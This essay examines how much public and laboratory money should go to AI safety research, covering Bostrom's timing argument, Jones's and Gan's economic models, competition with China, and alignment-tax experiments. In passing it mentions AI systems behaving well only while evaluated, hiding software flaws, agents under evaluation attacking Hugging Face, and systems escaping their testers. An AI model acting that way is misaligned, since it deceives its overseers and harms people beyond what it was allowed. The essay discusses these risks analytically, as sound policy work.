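Research takes time, and more money can't always speed it up. Suppose a safety method needs four studies of three years each, and each study depends on the one before. The method will take 12 years on any budget, so a government that starts eight years before it needs the method will be four years late. Bengio and colleagues thought that AI able to outperform people across many critical fields might arrive within the current decade or the next, and that its safety problems were unlikely to solve themselves as systems improved. Earlier findings can also be used for longer. Gan (2026) models this formally in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, where safety knowledge reduces every later danger.

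All of this assumes that the early findings will still apply when dangerous systems arrive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a reason to doubt it. Until such a system exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research will progress moderately beforehand, very rapidly for some weeks or months after the system is built, and fast for about another year, then slow down as the easier problems run out. If he is right, a pound saved until the system exists could buy more safety than a pound spent today. But Bostrom did not measure these rates, and even tests on the real system could mislead, since Bengio and colleagues warn that an advanced system might behave well only because it is being evaluated.

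Early research can remain useful, though not all of it does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. Developers later used the same approach to make large language models follow instructions. Around 2017, other researchers were studying the mathematics of idealised reasoning agents, but that work plays little part in how companies train language models. These two examples were picked with hindsight, so they can't show how often early research proves useful.

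Some researchers hope to hand much of the safety work to AI itself. One contributor to the discussion of *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* ranks computing power and access to models as the most important preparations for this. A public funder can provide computing power, negotiate for access, and train people to test models. Those people's skills are likely to outlast any particular technique. Such spending is a reasonable hedge because it retains more of its value if today's methods become obsolete, and because the rapid progress Bostrom expects would depend on having these people and machines ready.

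### Where the one-third figure comes from

Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited the stakes and, elsewhere in the paper, an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety. Both are reasons to increase spending on safety, but they don't establish how much is enough.

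Their only benchmark for the figure is that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If a budget covers only capability and safety research, giving safety a third leaves twice as much for capability, and equal funding would require giving safety half. A third for safety would match capability funding if another third went to something else, such as applied research, but they don't describe such a split.

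Deriving safety's share properly would mean comparing the marginal value of safety research with that of everything else in the budget. Suppose that every doubling of spending in a field brings the same extra benefit, so the first pounds do the most good. Safety should then get a third of the budget if doubling safety research is worth half as much as doubling everything else, half if the two doublings are worth the same, and a tenth if doubling safety research is worth only a ninth as much. Nobody has measured this ratio. Other figures include Kraprayoon's proposal of 5 to 10 per cent for American agencies and the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI promised to superintelligence alignment in 2023.

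Asking everyone to spend the same fraction on safety also seems odd. If companies neglect safety, a government that wants a third of all AI research to be about safety would have to spend well over a third of its own AI research budget on it. A health agency that mainly runs trials of diagnostic tools might not receive enough good safety proposals to spend a third of its budget on them. With a broad enough definition of safety, a ministry could also reach a third by relabelling what it already funds. The research agenda in the paper includes reducing bias, making systems robust and defending against cyberattacks, so the EDITH team's comparison of accuracy across ethnic groups could count as safety research.

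If safety's share of funding is similar to its share of publications, raising it to a third would mean increasing it more than tenfold. For some years, there might not be enough trained researchers to spend the money well. The proposal is best understood as a judgement that safety should be one of the main purposes of AI research. The arguments support that judgement, but they don't show that safety's share should be a third.

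### The cost of delay

The case for applications starts with people who are already ill or poor, whom AI could help. The later that help comes, the fewer of them it reaches, and those who die waiting cannot be compensated. At the EDITH trial's threshold of one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, a programme that screens a million women a year would find 1,000 more cancers each year. A year's delay would mean that 1,000 women learned of their cancer later or not at all, although not all of those cancers would have been fatal.

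Research funding reduces such delays only when a lack of research causes them. Bostrom (2026) points out that new medicines still have to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. A hospital tool may be delayed by a lack of evidence that it works safely, in which case spending on assurance is also the quickest way to get its benefits.

Bostrom makes a far larger claim about superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. In the simplest version, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

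(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. In many cases he favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before its full release.

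In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept a large chance of dying soon in exchange for a very long life, and thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people and that his results alone do not imply any policy. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* defends the calculation as one component of a fuller moral view. That is fair, but it means nobody should quote the 97 per cent as an acceptable level of risk.

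In Bostrom's model, faster safety progress makes existing people better off because it lowers the danger at launch, whatever the launch date. The 170,000 daily deaths are an argument against slowing AI down, but moving a grant from an applied project to a safety project hardly does that. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions therefore still has a strong reason to fund safety research.

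### Diffusion and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a single decisive launch. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. They argue that AI affects the world mainly when organisations adopt it, that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous, and that people will therefore have time to notice problems and stay in control. They conclude that governments should help useful AI spread and should build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

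This changes which safety research looks worthwhile. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect more from email filters and other defences outside the model than from safeguards within it. They also want funding for research on how criminals use AI, about which little is known. Both would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives.

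Their weakest premise is that AI becomes dangerous only after it is adopted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation inside OpenAI, so hospitals' and banks' slowness to adopt AI gave no protection. An AI developer can also use its newest model for its own research long before releasing it to customers. Resilience would still have helped, since a better-defended company is harder to break into, but it can't replace research on controlling AI systems.

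Castro adds that slowing AI would deprive safety researchers of better tools, because more capable models could look for software flaws, test safeguards and help with interpretability. This is plausible, and Bostrom assumes something similar. Bengio and colleagues argue, however, that people must learn to make AI systems safe before they can rely on powerful ones for defence. An untrustworthy AI system might overlook flaws or hide them, so the benefit Castro hopes for depends partly on the alignment research he also wants to fund.

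### Competition with China

The argument from competition is that AI brings economic and military power, that China will pursue AI whatever other countries do, and that a country which holds back will lose its influence and its say over how the technology is used. On this view, public money should go to capability and adoption. President Trump made the same argument when he wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a post that Mills quoted in September 2026.

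Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, answers the argument on its own terms. The paper describes five contests: to develop the most advanced AI, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the world market, to gain military power from it, and to avoid a disaster caused by cutting corners on safety. Jackson argues that coming first in development only starts a stream of benefits, which accidents and misuse reduce, so what matters is the net benefit over time.

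Suppose one country gains 100 a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to accidents and attacks, while its rival starts two years later and loses only 10. The leader accumulates 60 a year and the rival 90, so the rival catches up in the sixth year and then stays ahead. Jackson's conclusion depends on accidents doing a lot of damage and on preparation being able to reduce it. It also assumes that the leader can't use its two years to shut the rival out for good, which people who expect the first superintelligence to confer permanent dominance would dispute.

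Even someone who wants America to keep its lead in AI has little reason to oppose public safety research, because moving a few hundred million dollars to it from general capability research would barely change when an American company reached any milestone. Some safety work also protects that lead, such as research on preventing foreign states from stealing models. Competition is a better argument against unilateral limits on AI development, or for public spending on adoption in neglected industries, than it is against safety research. Nielsen (2023) remarks in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that anyone who justifies building advanced AI by asking what would happen if China did it first has already given up a good deal of choice.

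### Present harms

Other critics think that money for extreme risks comes at the expense of people whom AI already harms. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on imagined dangers. They pointed instead to worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. On this view, a limited budget should go to known harms first, because the harms of biased or fraudulent AI are certain and have identifiable victims, while the extreme risks are speculative.

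Bengio and colleagues, whose paper also discusses bias and misinformation, deny that funders must choose between present and emerging risks, saying the two often have similar mechanisms and solutions. This is clearly right for some research, because independent auditing, incident reporting and methods for seeing why a model reached a decision could expose discrimination as well as hidden aims. But other research helps with only one kind of risk. A pensioner who has lost savings to a scammer using a cloned voice needs better bank checks and policing, and a proof about superintelligent agents would not help.

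One kind of research can take money from the other only if the two share a budget, as Krakovna's point about separate donors implied. Under the one-third proposal they would, because bias and loss of control would compete for the same third. Public attention seems less limited than money. Hoes and Gilardi reported in 2025 that people who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. That counts against the claim that worrying about one makes people worry less about the other, though it isn't evidence of how ministries divide their spending.

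*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against the opposite extreme of putting everything into alignment in the belief that an aligned superintelligence would later solve all other problems. It argues for preparing for a wider range of challenges. A government would have another reason to reject that extreme, because people who already suffer from fraud or discrimination are entitled to its help now.

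### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are about facts that nobody can yet establish, including how quickly organisations will adopt AI, whether methods tested on today's models will work on later ones, how much accidents will cost, and whether safety grants replace spending on present harms. Time and research could narrow these disagreements. The probability of extinction is also a factual matter, but nobody would survive the event that would confirm the highest estimates.

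Other disagreements would remain even with perfect forecasts. Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, whereas Häggström also cares about those who may live later. People disagree about how much to discount later benefits, and in Bostrom's basic model a higher discount rate favours a longer wait before launch. They disagree about whether to give extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor. Doing so would favour an earlier launch, because these people have the least time left or the least to lose. They also disagree about whether a company or government may expose everyone to a risk without their consent, and about how much more a government owes its own citizens than foreigners.

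Two funders may share all these values and still divide their budgets differently because one expects early alignment research to remain useful and the other doesn't. Through further argument they can identify which assumption they disagree on, but not how much another £10 million of interpretability research would reduce any risk, or how many months sooner the same money would bring a good screening tool into clinics.

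## Economic models of safety spending and the pace of AI

Economists can work out what would follow from a guess about those missing facts, though they can't supply the facts themselves. Several have built models in which AI brings both faster growth and a risk of extinction. Depending on the assumptions, the models imply that society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or refuse a 3 per cent chance, and spend anywhere from nothing to almost 30 per cent of national income on safety. A few assumptions explain most of this spread.

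### The value of a statistical life

Anyone who weighs extinction against growth has to compare deaths with money. Governments already do this when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay to avoid a small risk and isn't a price for any particular person. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, they prevent one death on average and pay $10 million between them. American environmental and transport agencies use values of around $10 million or more, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

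In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones turned this figure into a value for one year of life. If the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. Consumption was about $40,000 per person a year, so Jones took a year of life to be worth about six years of consumption.

### When to stop using a dangerous technology

*The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, asks how long society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Let *g* be the yearly growth in consumption while the AI is in use, *d* the chance of extinction in each year of use, and *T* the number of years. Here *c* stands for consumption per person, not crowding out, and *c*₀ is its level today. After *T* years,

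*c* = *c*₀ × e^(*gT*),

where e is about 2.718, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*dT*).

Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, with death counting as zero, and *u*′(*c*) the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption. A year of life, measured in years of consumption, is then worth

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)).

Another year of AI raises consumption by *g* but brings a chance *d* of losing lives that are worth *v*(*c*) a year. The gamble is worth taking while *d* × *v*(*c*) is less than *g*, so society should stop when

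*v*(*c*) = *g* / *d*.

As people get richer, they value extra goods less and staying alive more, so *v*(*c*) rises until the gamble is no longer worth repeating. Population size and the weight people give to the future multiply the gain and the loss equally, so neither affects whether the gamble is worth taking.

Suppose that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and brings a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, so that *g*/*d* is 10. Suppose also that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Economists call this logarithmic utility. The value of a year of life is then

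*v*(*c*) = 6 + ln(*c*/*c*₀),

where ln is the natural logarithm and 6 is today's value. It reaches 10 when ln(*c*/*c*₀) is 4, which means that consumption has grown about 55-fold. At 10 per cent a year this takes 4/0.10 = 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent. Society should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

Jones tried yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent, which he described as "completely made up", and the result is extremely sensitive to them. At 2 per cent, *g*/*d* is 5, which is below today's value of life, so society shouldn't use the AI at all. The result also depends on the choice of economic statistics. In the 2025 paper Jones put consumption at $56,000 per person, which makes a year of life worth only about 4.5 years of consumption. Society should then use the AI for about five years despite the 2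 per cent risk.

The answer also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with γ (gamma), which is 1 in the logarithmic case, though they often assume it is higher. If γ is 2 and consumption today counts as 1, a year's well-being is 7 − 1/*c*. Well-being is then 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would improve life by no more than a sixth. The value of a year of life is now 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57 per cent. Society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years.

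Jones points out that people with different incomes would disagree about such a gamble. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the formula implies that someone who consumes half the average would want to use the AI for about 11 years, while someone who consumes twice the average would not want to use it at all. A government that relies on the average value of life takes a side in this disagreement.

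Jones's second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. Let *D* be the chance that everyone dies when society adopts AI, *U*₀ the total well-being people can expect without it, and *U*₁ the total if they adopt it and survive. Adoption is worthwhile if (1 − *D*) × *U*₁ is greater than *U*₀, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for AI that raises growth to 10 per cent and for AI that immediately makes consumption unlimited.

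| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption, same death rate | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than greater wealth does, because more goods add little to an already comfortable life, while extra years add well-being roughly in proportion to their number. But Jones assumes that only the dangerous AI would bring longer lives. If ordinary medicine and safer tools would have halved the death rate anyway, the limit on acceptable risk, with unlimited consumption and γ at 2, would fall from 30.4 per cent to about 6 per cent. People who justify racing towards the most capable systems by their medical benefits therefore need to show that less dangerous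 systems couldn't provide them.

Caring more about future generations lowers the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, since extinction would destroy more of what matters. But it can raise the acceptable risk if AI lengthens lives, since all those generations would benefit. Jones gives the example of a world where the same number of people are born every year. If AI doubled their lifespan, someone who wanted to maximise total well-being and didn't discount the future would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

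In Jones's model, the risk from AI does not depend on safety spending. He lists this among the model's omissions, since safety work might lower the risk and make waiting worthwhile. An online extension of *The AI Dilemma* therefore added the option of a pause. In August 2025 its author reported a programming error that had kept the code from finding the best pauses. With the error corrected, some pause was best in certain cases.

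The stopping rule can also show what successful safety research would be worth. With γ at 2, halving the yearly risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent would raise *g*/*d* to 20. Society should then use the AI for 11 years instead of 4.5, and consumption would triple over that time. The total risk of extinction would rise slightly, from 4.4 to 5.3 per cent, because people would use a safer technology for longer. On these assumptions, the main benefit of safety research would be economic growth that was previously too dangerous to pursue.

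### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will go ahead and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. If AI brings a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and a life is worth $10 million, removing the risk is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than American GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but the payment protects all of someone's remaining years, and people could spread it over the time before the danger arrives. Over 20 years it would be $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of GDP per person.

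Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. This shows that a society can bear such a cost for a while but not, as Jones acknowledges, that the cost was worthwhile. People may also be less willing to pay for protection from a danger they can't yet see.

The multiplication also applies the value of a statistical life to risks much larger than the ones used to estimate it. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. Jones's full model partly corrects for this, because people who spend more on safety have less left to live on and become more reluctant to spend another dollar.

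In that model a person with income *y* spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. After a period of *T* years comes a single chance of extinction, *D*(*x*), which is smaller the more people have spent. The person chooses *x* to make

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *D*(*x*)) × β × *V*

as large as possible, where *V* is the well-being from the rest of the person's life and β (beta), a little below 1, discounts it because it comes later. Jones shows that the best share of income to spend, *m*, satisfies

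*m* / (1 − *m*) = η × *D* × *L*.

Here η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent, and *L* is the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption. Dividing a life's value of $10 million by annual consumption of $56,000 gives an *L* of about 180. If the risk is 1 per cent and η is only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, and the person should spend about 1.8 per cent of income.

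For more exact answers Jones had to specify how spending reduces risk. Let *D*₀ be the risk if nobody spends anything, φ (phi) the fraction that money could ever remove, and ξ (xi) the fraction of that removable part that a whole year's GDP would remove. After society has spent *n* years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

*D*₀ × (1 − φ) + *D*₀ × φ × (1 − ξ)^*n*.

In the baseline, *D*₀ is 1 per cent, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger arrives in ten years. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on safety every year, which adds up to 1.58 years' worth of GDP over the decade. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and this amount removes two-thirds of that half, leaving a risk of 0.67 per cent. The table shows how Jones's answer changes when one assumption changes.

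| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
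| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Optimal spending is highest when spending a year's GDP would remove about half of the removable risk. Less is worth spending if the money does little to reduce risk, and a smaller sum is enough if the money is very effective.

Under some assumptions, society should spend nothing on AI safety. By Jones's approximation, it should spend something only if ξ × *T* × *W* is greater than 1, where *W* is what people would pay, in years of income, to eliminate all the removable risk. Above 1, the first dollar protects lives worth more than a dollar. In the baseline *W* is 0.6, so the first dollar is worth about 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = $3. It would be worth 60 cents if safety spending were only a fifth as effective, or 30 cents if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent.

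Jones then ran the model ten million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk anywhere between zero and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds. The share of runs depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that spending is worthwhile. The results show that a modest risk is enough to justify large sums if the spending reduces that risk reasonably well. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1 per cent risk would justify "economically large and meaningful" action.

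These results don't depend on concern for distant generations. Jones's baseline counts only the remaining lives of the people who pay for safety. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of all future people, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

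One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to a Stanford article republished by Quality Digest. That is more than private investors put into American AI companies in 2025. Research could hardly absorb that much money soon, and Jones never says that all of it should go to research. In his formula, the remaining risk depends only on the total spent by the time the danger arrives, so a dollar in the last year helps as much as a dollar in the first. That can't be true if a safety method needs several studies done in sequence.

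The model also implies that small countries have less reason to fund safety research alone, because the fall in risk depends on total spending. Suppose a country had an eighth of America's population and the same income per person. If it acted alone and counted only its own citizens' lives, its first dollar would be worth an eighth of $3, or about 38 cents, so it should spend nothing. Safety research would make sense for such a country if it counted foreign lives, if other countries agreed to share the cost, or if it could fund unusually effective projects.

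### How well a $10 billion programme would have to work

Jones had to guess how much safety a given amount of spending would buy. A break-even analysis avoids this guess by calculating the smallest effect that would justify a programme's cost. RAND published a report in October 2025 on what must be true for measures against AI risks to be worth their costs. In March 2026 Society Speaks, a discussion site, listed an analysis that applied the method to a major national investment in trustworthy AI research, under various assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

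Let *C* be the cost of a research programme, *A* the losses that AI would cause without it, *q* the fraction of those losses that it prevents, and *B* any other benefits, such as earlier adoption of useful tools. The programme breaks even when

*q* × *A* + *B* = *C*.

Jackson, who wrote the October 2025 report with David Frelinger, used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to sketch AI incidents that would cost from millions to billions of dollars. If such incidents would otherwise cost America $20 billion a year for ten years (an invented figure), a $10 billion programme would have to prevent 5 per cent of the damage to break even. If it prevented only deaths, it would have to prevent 1,000, valued at $10 million each.

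The required effect on extinction risk is much smaller. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the programme would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by about three in a million. It could also pay for itself through *B* alone. If generative AI benefits Americans by $172 billion a year, as Stanford HAI estimated, raising that benefit by 0.6 per cent for ten years would cover the programme's $10 billion cost.

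Nobody could verify such a tiny fall in the risk of extinction. A 5 per cent fall in the cost of accidents is much harder to achieve, but insurers and regulators could look for it in their records. If a programme has a good chance of achieving that, people can support it without agreeing about the risk of extinction.

Breaking even is also a low standard when money is limited, since another project might return more for every dollar.

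### Who should give up computing power

Governments can also increase safety research by making AI laboratories devote more of their own computing power to it. Gan asks whether laboratories should take that computing power from their customers or from their capability researchers.

In Gan's model, a laboratory needs 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms the best human experts. Its computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, it gives 50 per cent of this power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Halving the share for capability research lengthens this period by only 4.1 months, partly because the slower laboratory has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

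Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which makes every later month less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe per month is

(*h* + *k* × *p*) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the danger of having a system as capable as the current one, *p* is the pace at which capability improves, and *k* is the danger that comes with each unit of improvement. In Gan's model the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Slowing down doesn't change how much capability improves in total, so the danger from *k* stays the same, but the laboratory spends more months exposed to *h*. In return, safety researchers have more time to learn before each advance.

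In Gan's model, the regulator can take away 11.5 per cent of the services customers would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the laboratory diverts a constant share of its computing power from customers, safety's share can rise from 5 to 14.8 per cent. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows only with the square root of safety's share. Nearly tripling that share therefore makes safety learning about 36 per cent faster.

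Taking computing power from capability research rather than from customers would reduce the danger by 25 per cent more per unit, because it would also allow more time. But it would delay the end of capability research, when its computers become free for customers. If customers could use all of those computers, they would eventually have 95 per cent of the laboratory's computing power, so they would lose a great deal from a delay and would do better to give up computing power from the start. If they could use none of them, they would lose little from a delay, and capability research should give up computing power as well. Gan finds that the threshold between these two cases is where customers would eventually have 63.5 per cent of the laboratory's computing power.

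This threshold varies. If customers are already giving up a lot, each further cut hurts them more, and at three times the baseline limit on lost services it is always cheaper to take the next unit from capability research. Capability research is also the cheaper source if it starts with more than 64 per cent of the computing power, because each cut then causes less delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers, which would meet this condition. But Gan also says that customers may account for up to 38 per cent, which would leave as little as 62 per cent for everything else, below the 64 per cent needed, so the conclusion is less secure.

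If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, taking computing power from customers and using more of it early lowers the chance to 51 per cent. A 25 per cent chance falls to 14 per cent. The accumulated danger falls by roughly half in both cases. The best policy Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point, so at this budget the risk hardly depends on whether the computing power comes only from customers or also from capability research.

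However, Gan assumes that safety research works this well. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as does the judgement that stricter safety rules would lower it to 40 per cent. Gan interpreted those rules as a 12-month pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would have that effect. If a year of safety research would achieve much less, the fall from 75 to 51 per cent would be much smaller. Gan also assumes that knowledge never becomes obsolete and that the danger ends once the most capable system exists.

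Gan recommends using more computing power early because early knowledge gives protection for longer. This advice holds unless safety research becomes more productive very quickly as AI improves, which Bostrom expects to happen once superintelligence exists.

### Waiting to learn how dangerous a technology is

In the models so far, society knows the risk in advance. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied what to do when people learn about a technology's risks only over time. According to Jones, they showed that delay can be best if some of the damage would be irreversible.

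As an invented example, suppose a technology is equally likely to bring a benefit of 100 or a loss of 150. Adopting it now is worth −25 on average. Waiting a year reduces the possible benefit to 80 but reveals whether the technology is safe, so people can reject it if it isn't. Waiting is therefore worth 40 on average. If people could withdraw a harmful technology after losing only 10, adopting it now would be worth 45, which is better than waiting.

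Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. Gan contrasts Acemoglu and Lensman's result with work by the economist Joshua Gans, in which people learn about a technology by using it, so they should generally adopt it faster. A limited trial such as EDITH can let researchers learn from use before most people are exposed, but it cannot limit the damage from a system that might escape the people testing it.

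Delay may itself be dangerous if the present is already risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell describe a "time of perils" in which people have dangerous technology but are too poor to spend enough on protection, and suggest that faster growth may be better because it shortens this period. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, shortening the period from 30 years to 15 lowers the total risk from 26 to 14 per cent. But if the danger comes from each new advance rather than from the passing years, moving faster does not reduce the total risk. In Gan's baseline, half the danger at full speed comes from new advances and half from the passage of time.

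### What no model measures

None of these economists measured how much a given amount of research lowers the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, research has no effect on the risk. Jones tries a range of guesses in the 2025 paper, and Gan infers the effect from other people's judgement. Funders need this quantity most, because it largely determines the benefit *b* of a pound of safety research. Researchers can measure how much a new safeguard reduces successful attacks on a particular model, but they have no established way to convert that into a lower chance of catastrophe.

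The models also leave out applied research as an alternative use of the money. Jones weighs safety spending against private consumption, and Gan weighs it against services for a laboratory's customers. A research council would instead be giving up applied projects like EDITH, which may be worth more than they cost. In Jones's baseline, the first dollar of safety spending protects lives worth about $3. That is well above the value of a dollar of consumption, but only equal to the value of a dollar spent on an applied project that returns $3. The case for taxing people to fund more safety research is therefore stronger than the case for moving money from good applied projects.

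Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing safety's share before knowing how productive the research will be, unless safety work also speeds up capability. Whether it does is another gap, but an easier one to fill. Researchers can train a model with and without a safety method and compare what the two versions can do, without having to estimate the probability of extinction.

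## Experiments on whether safety and usefulness compete

If safety training makes a model worse at its other tasks, safety and usefulness compete, at least for that method. In experiments so far, the loss has ranged from half of a model's reasoning score to nothing the tests could detect.

### What safety training costs in performance

Askell and colleagues first studied the alignment tax, the cost of making a system safer, in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *SAVeR²* (2026) gives an exact definition for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. If *R*₀ is the model's reasoning score before safety training and *R*₁ its score afterwards, the tax is

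*R*₀ − *R*₁

when this is positive, and zero otherwise. The tax can therefore be zero, whereas *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause.

OpenAI's alignment team encountered the alignment tax in 2022 when it tried to make GPT-3 follow instructions. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, so it might respond to a request for a story with a list of similar requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the team retrained it in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate such answers. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to 33,000 requests, and the team trained a second model to predict their rankings.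 Finally, the team adjusted GPT-3 until it gave answers that the second model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

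But InstructGPT's scores fell on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. The team reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step of training. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but remained behind on translation and reading. The last step used less than 2 per cent of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at that point, spending on alignment would help OpenAI's customers more than spending on larger models.

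The tax was much higher in an experiment on reasoning models three years later. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three 32-billion-parameter models on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. One set of examples gave a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning. They then measured the models' reasoning on science and mathematics questions, and used another AI model to count harmful answers to 1,000 new questions. The table gives the results for their main model, s1.1-32B.

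| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more harmful, and safety training in turn weakened its reasoning. Training it to give short refusals removed nearly all the harm but left it worse at reasoning than before the reasoning training. Training it on SafeChain lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points but removed only about half the harm. For another model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered the score on a science test by 8 points without making the model safer.

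These losses may be larger than careful developers would see. The training with short refusals took ten minutes on eight chips, and it taught the model to think briefly as well as to refuse. Training on short answers to harmless questions might have done some of the same damage. One of the three reasoning tests has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's fall from 40 to 30 per cent on it is a difference of three problems.

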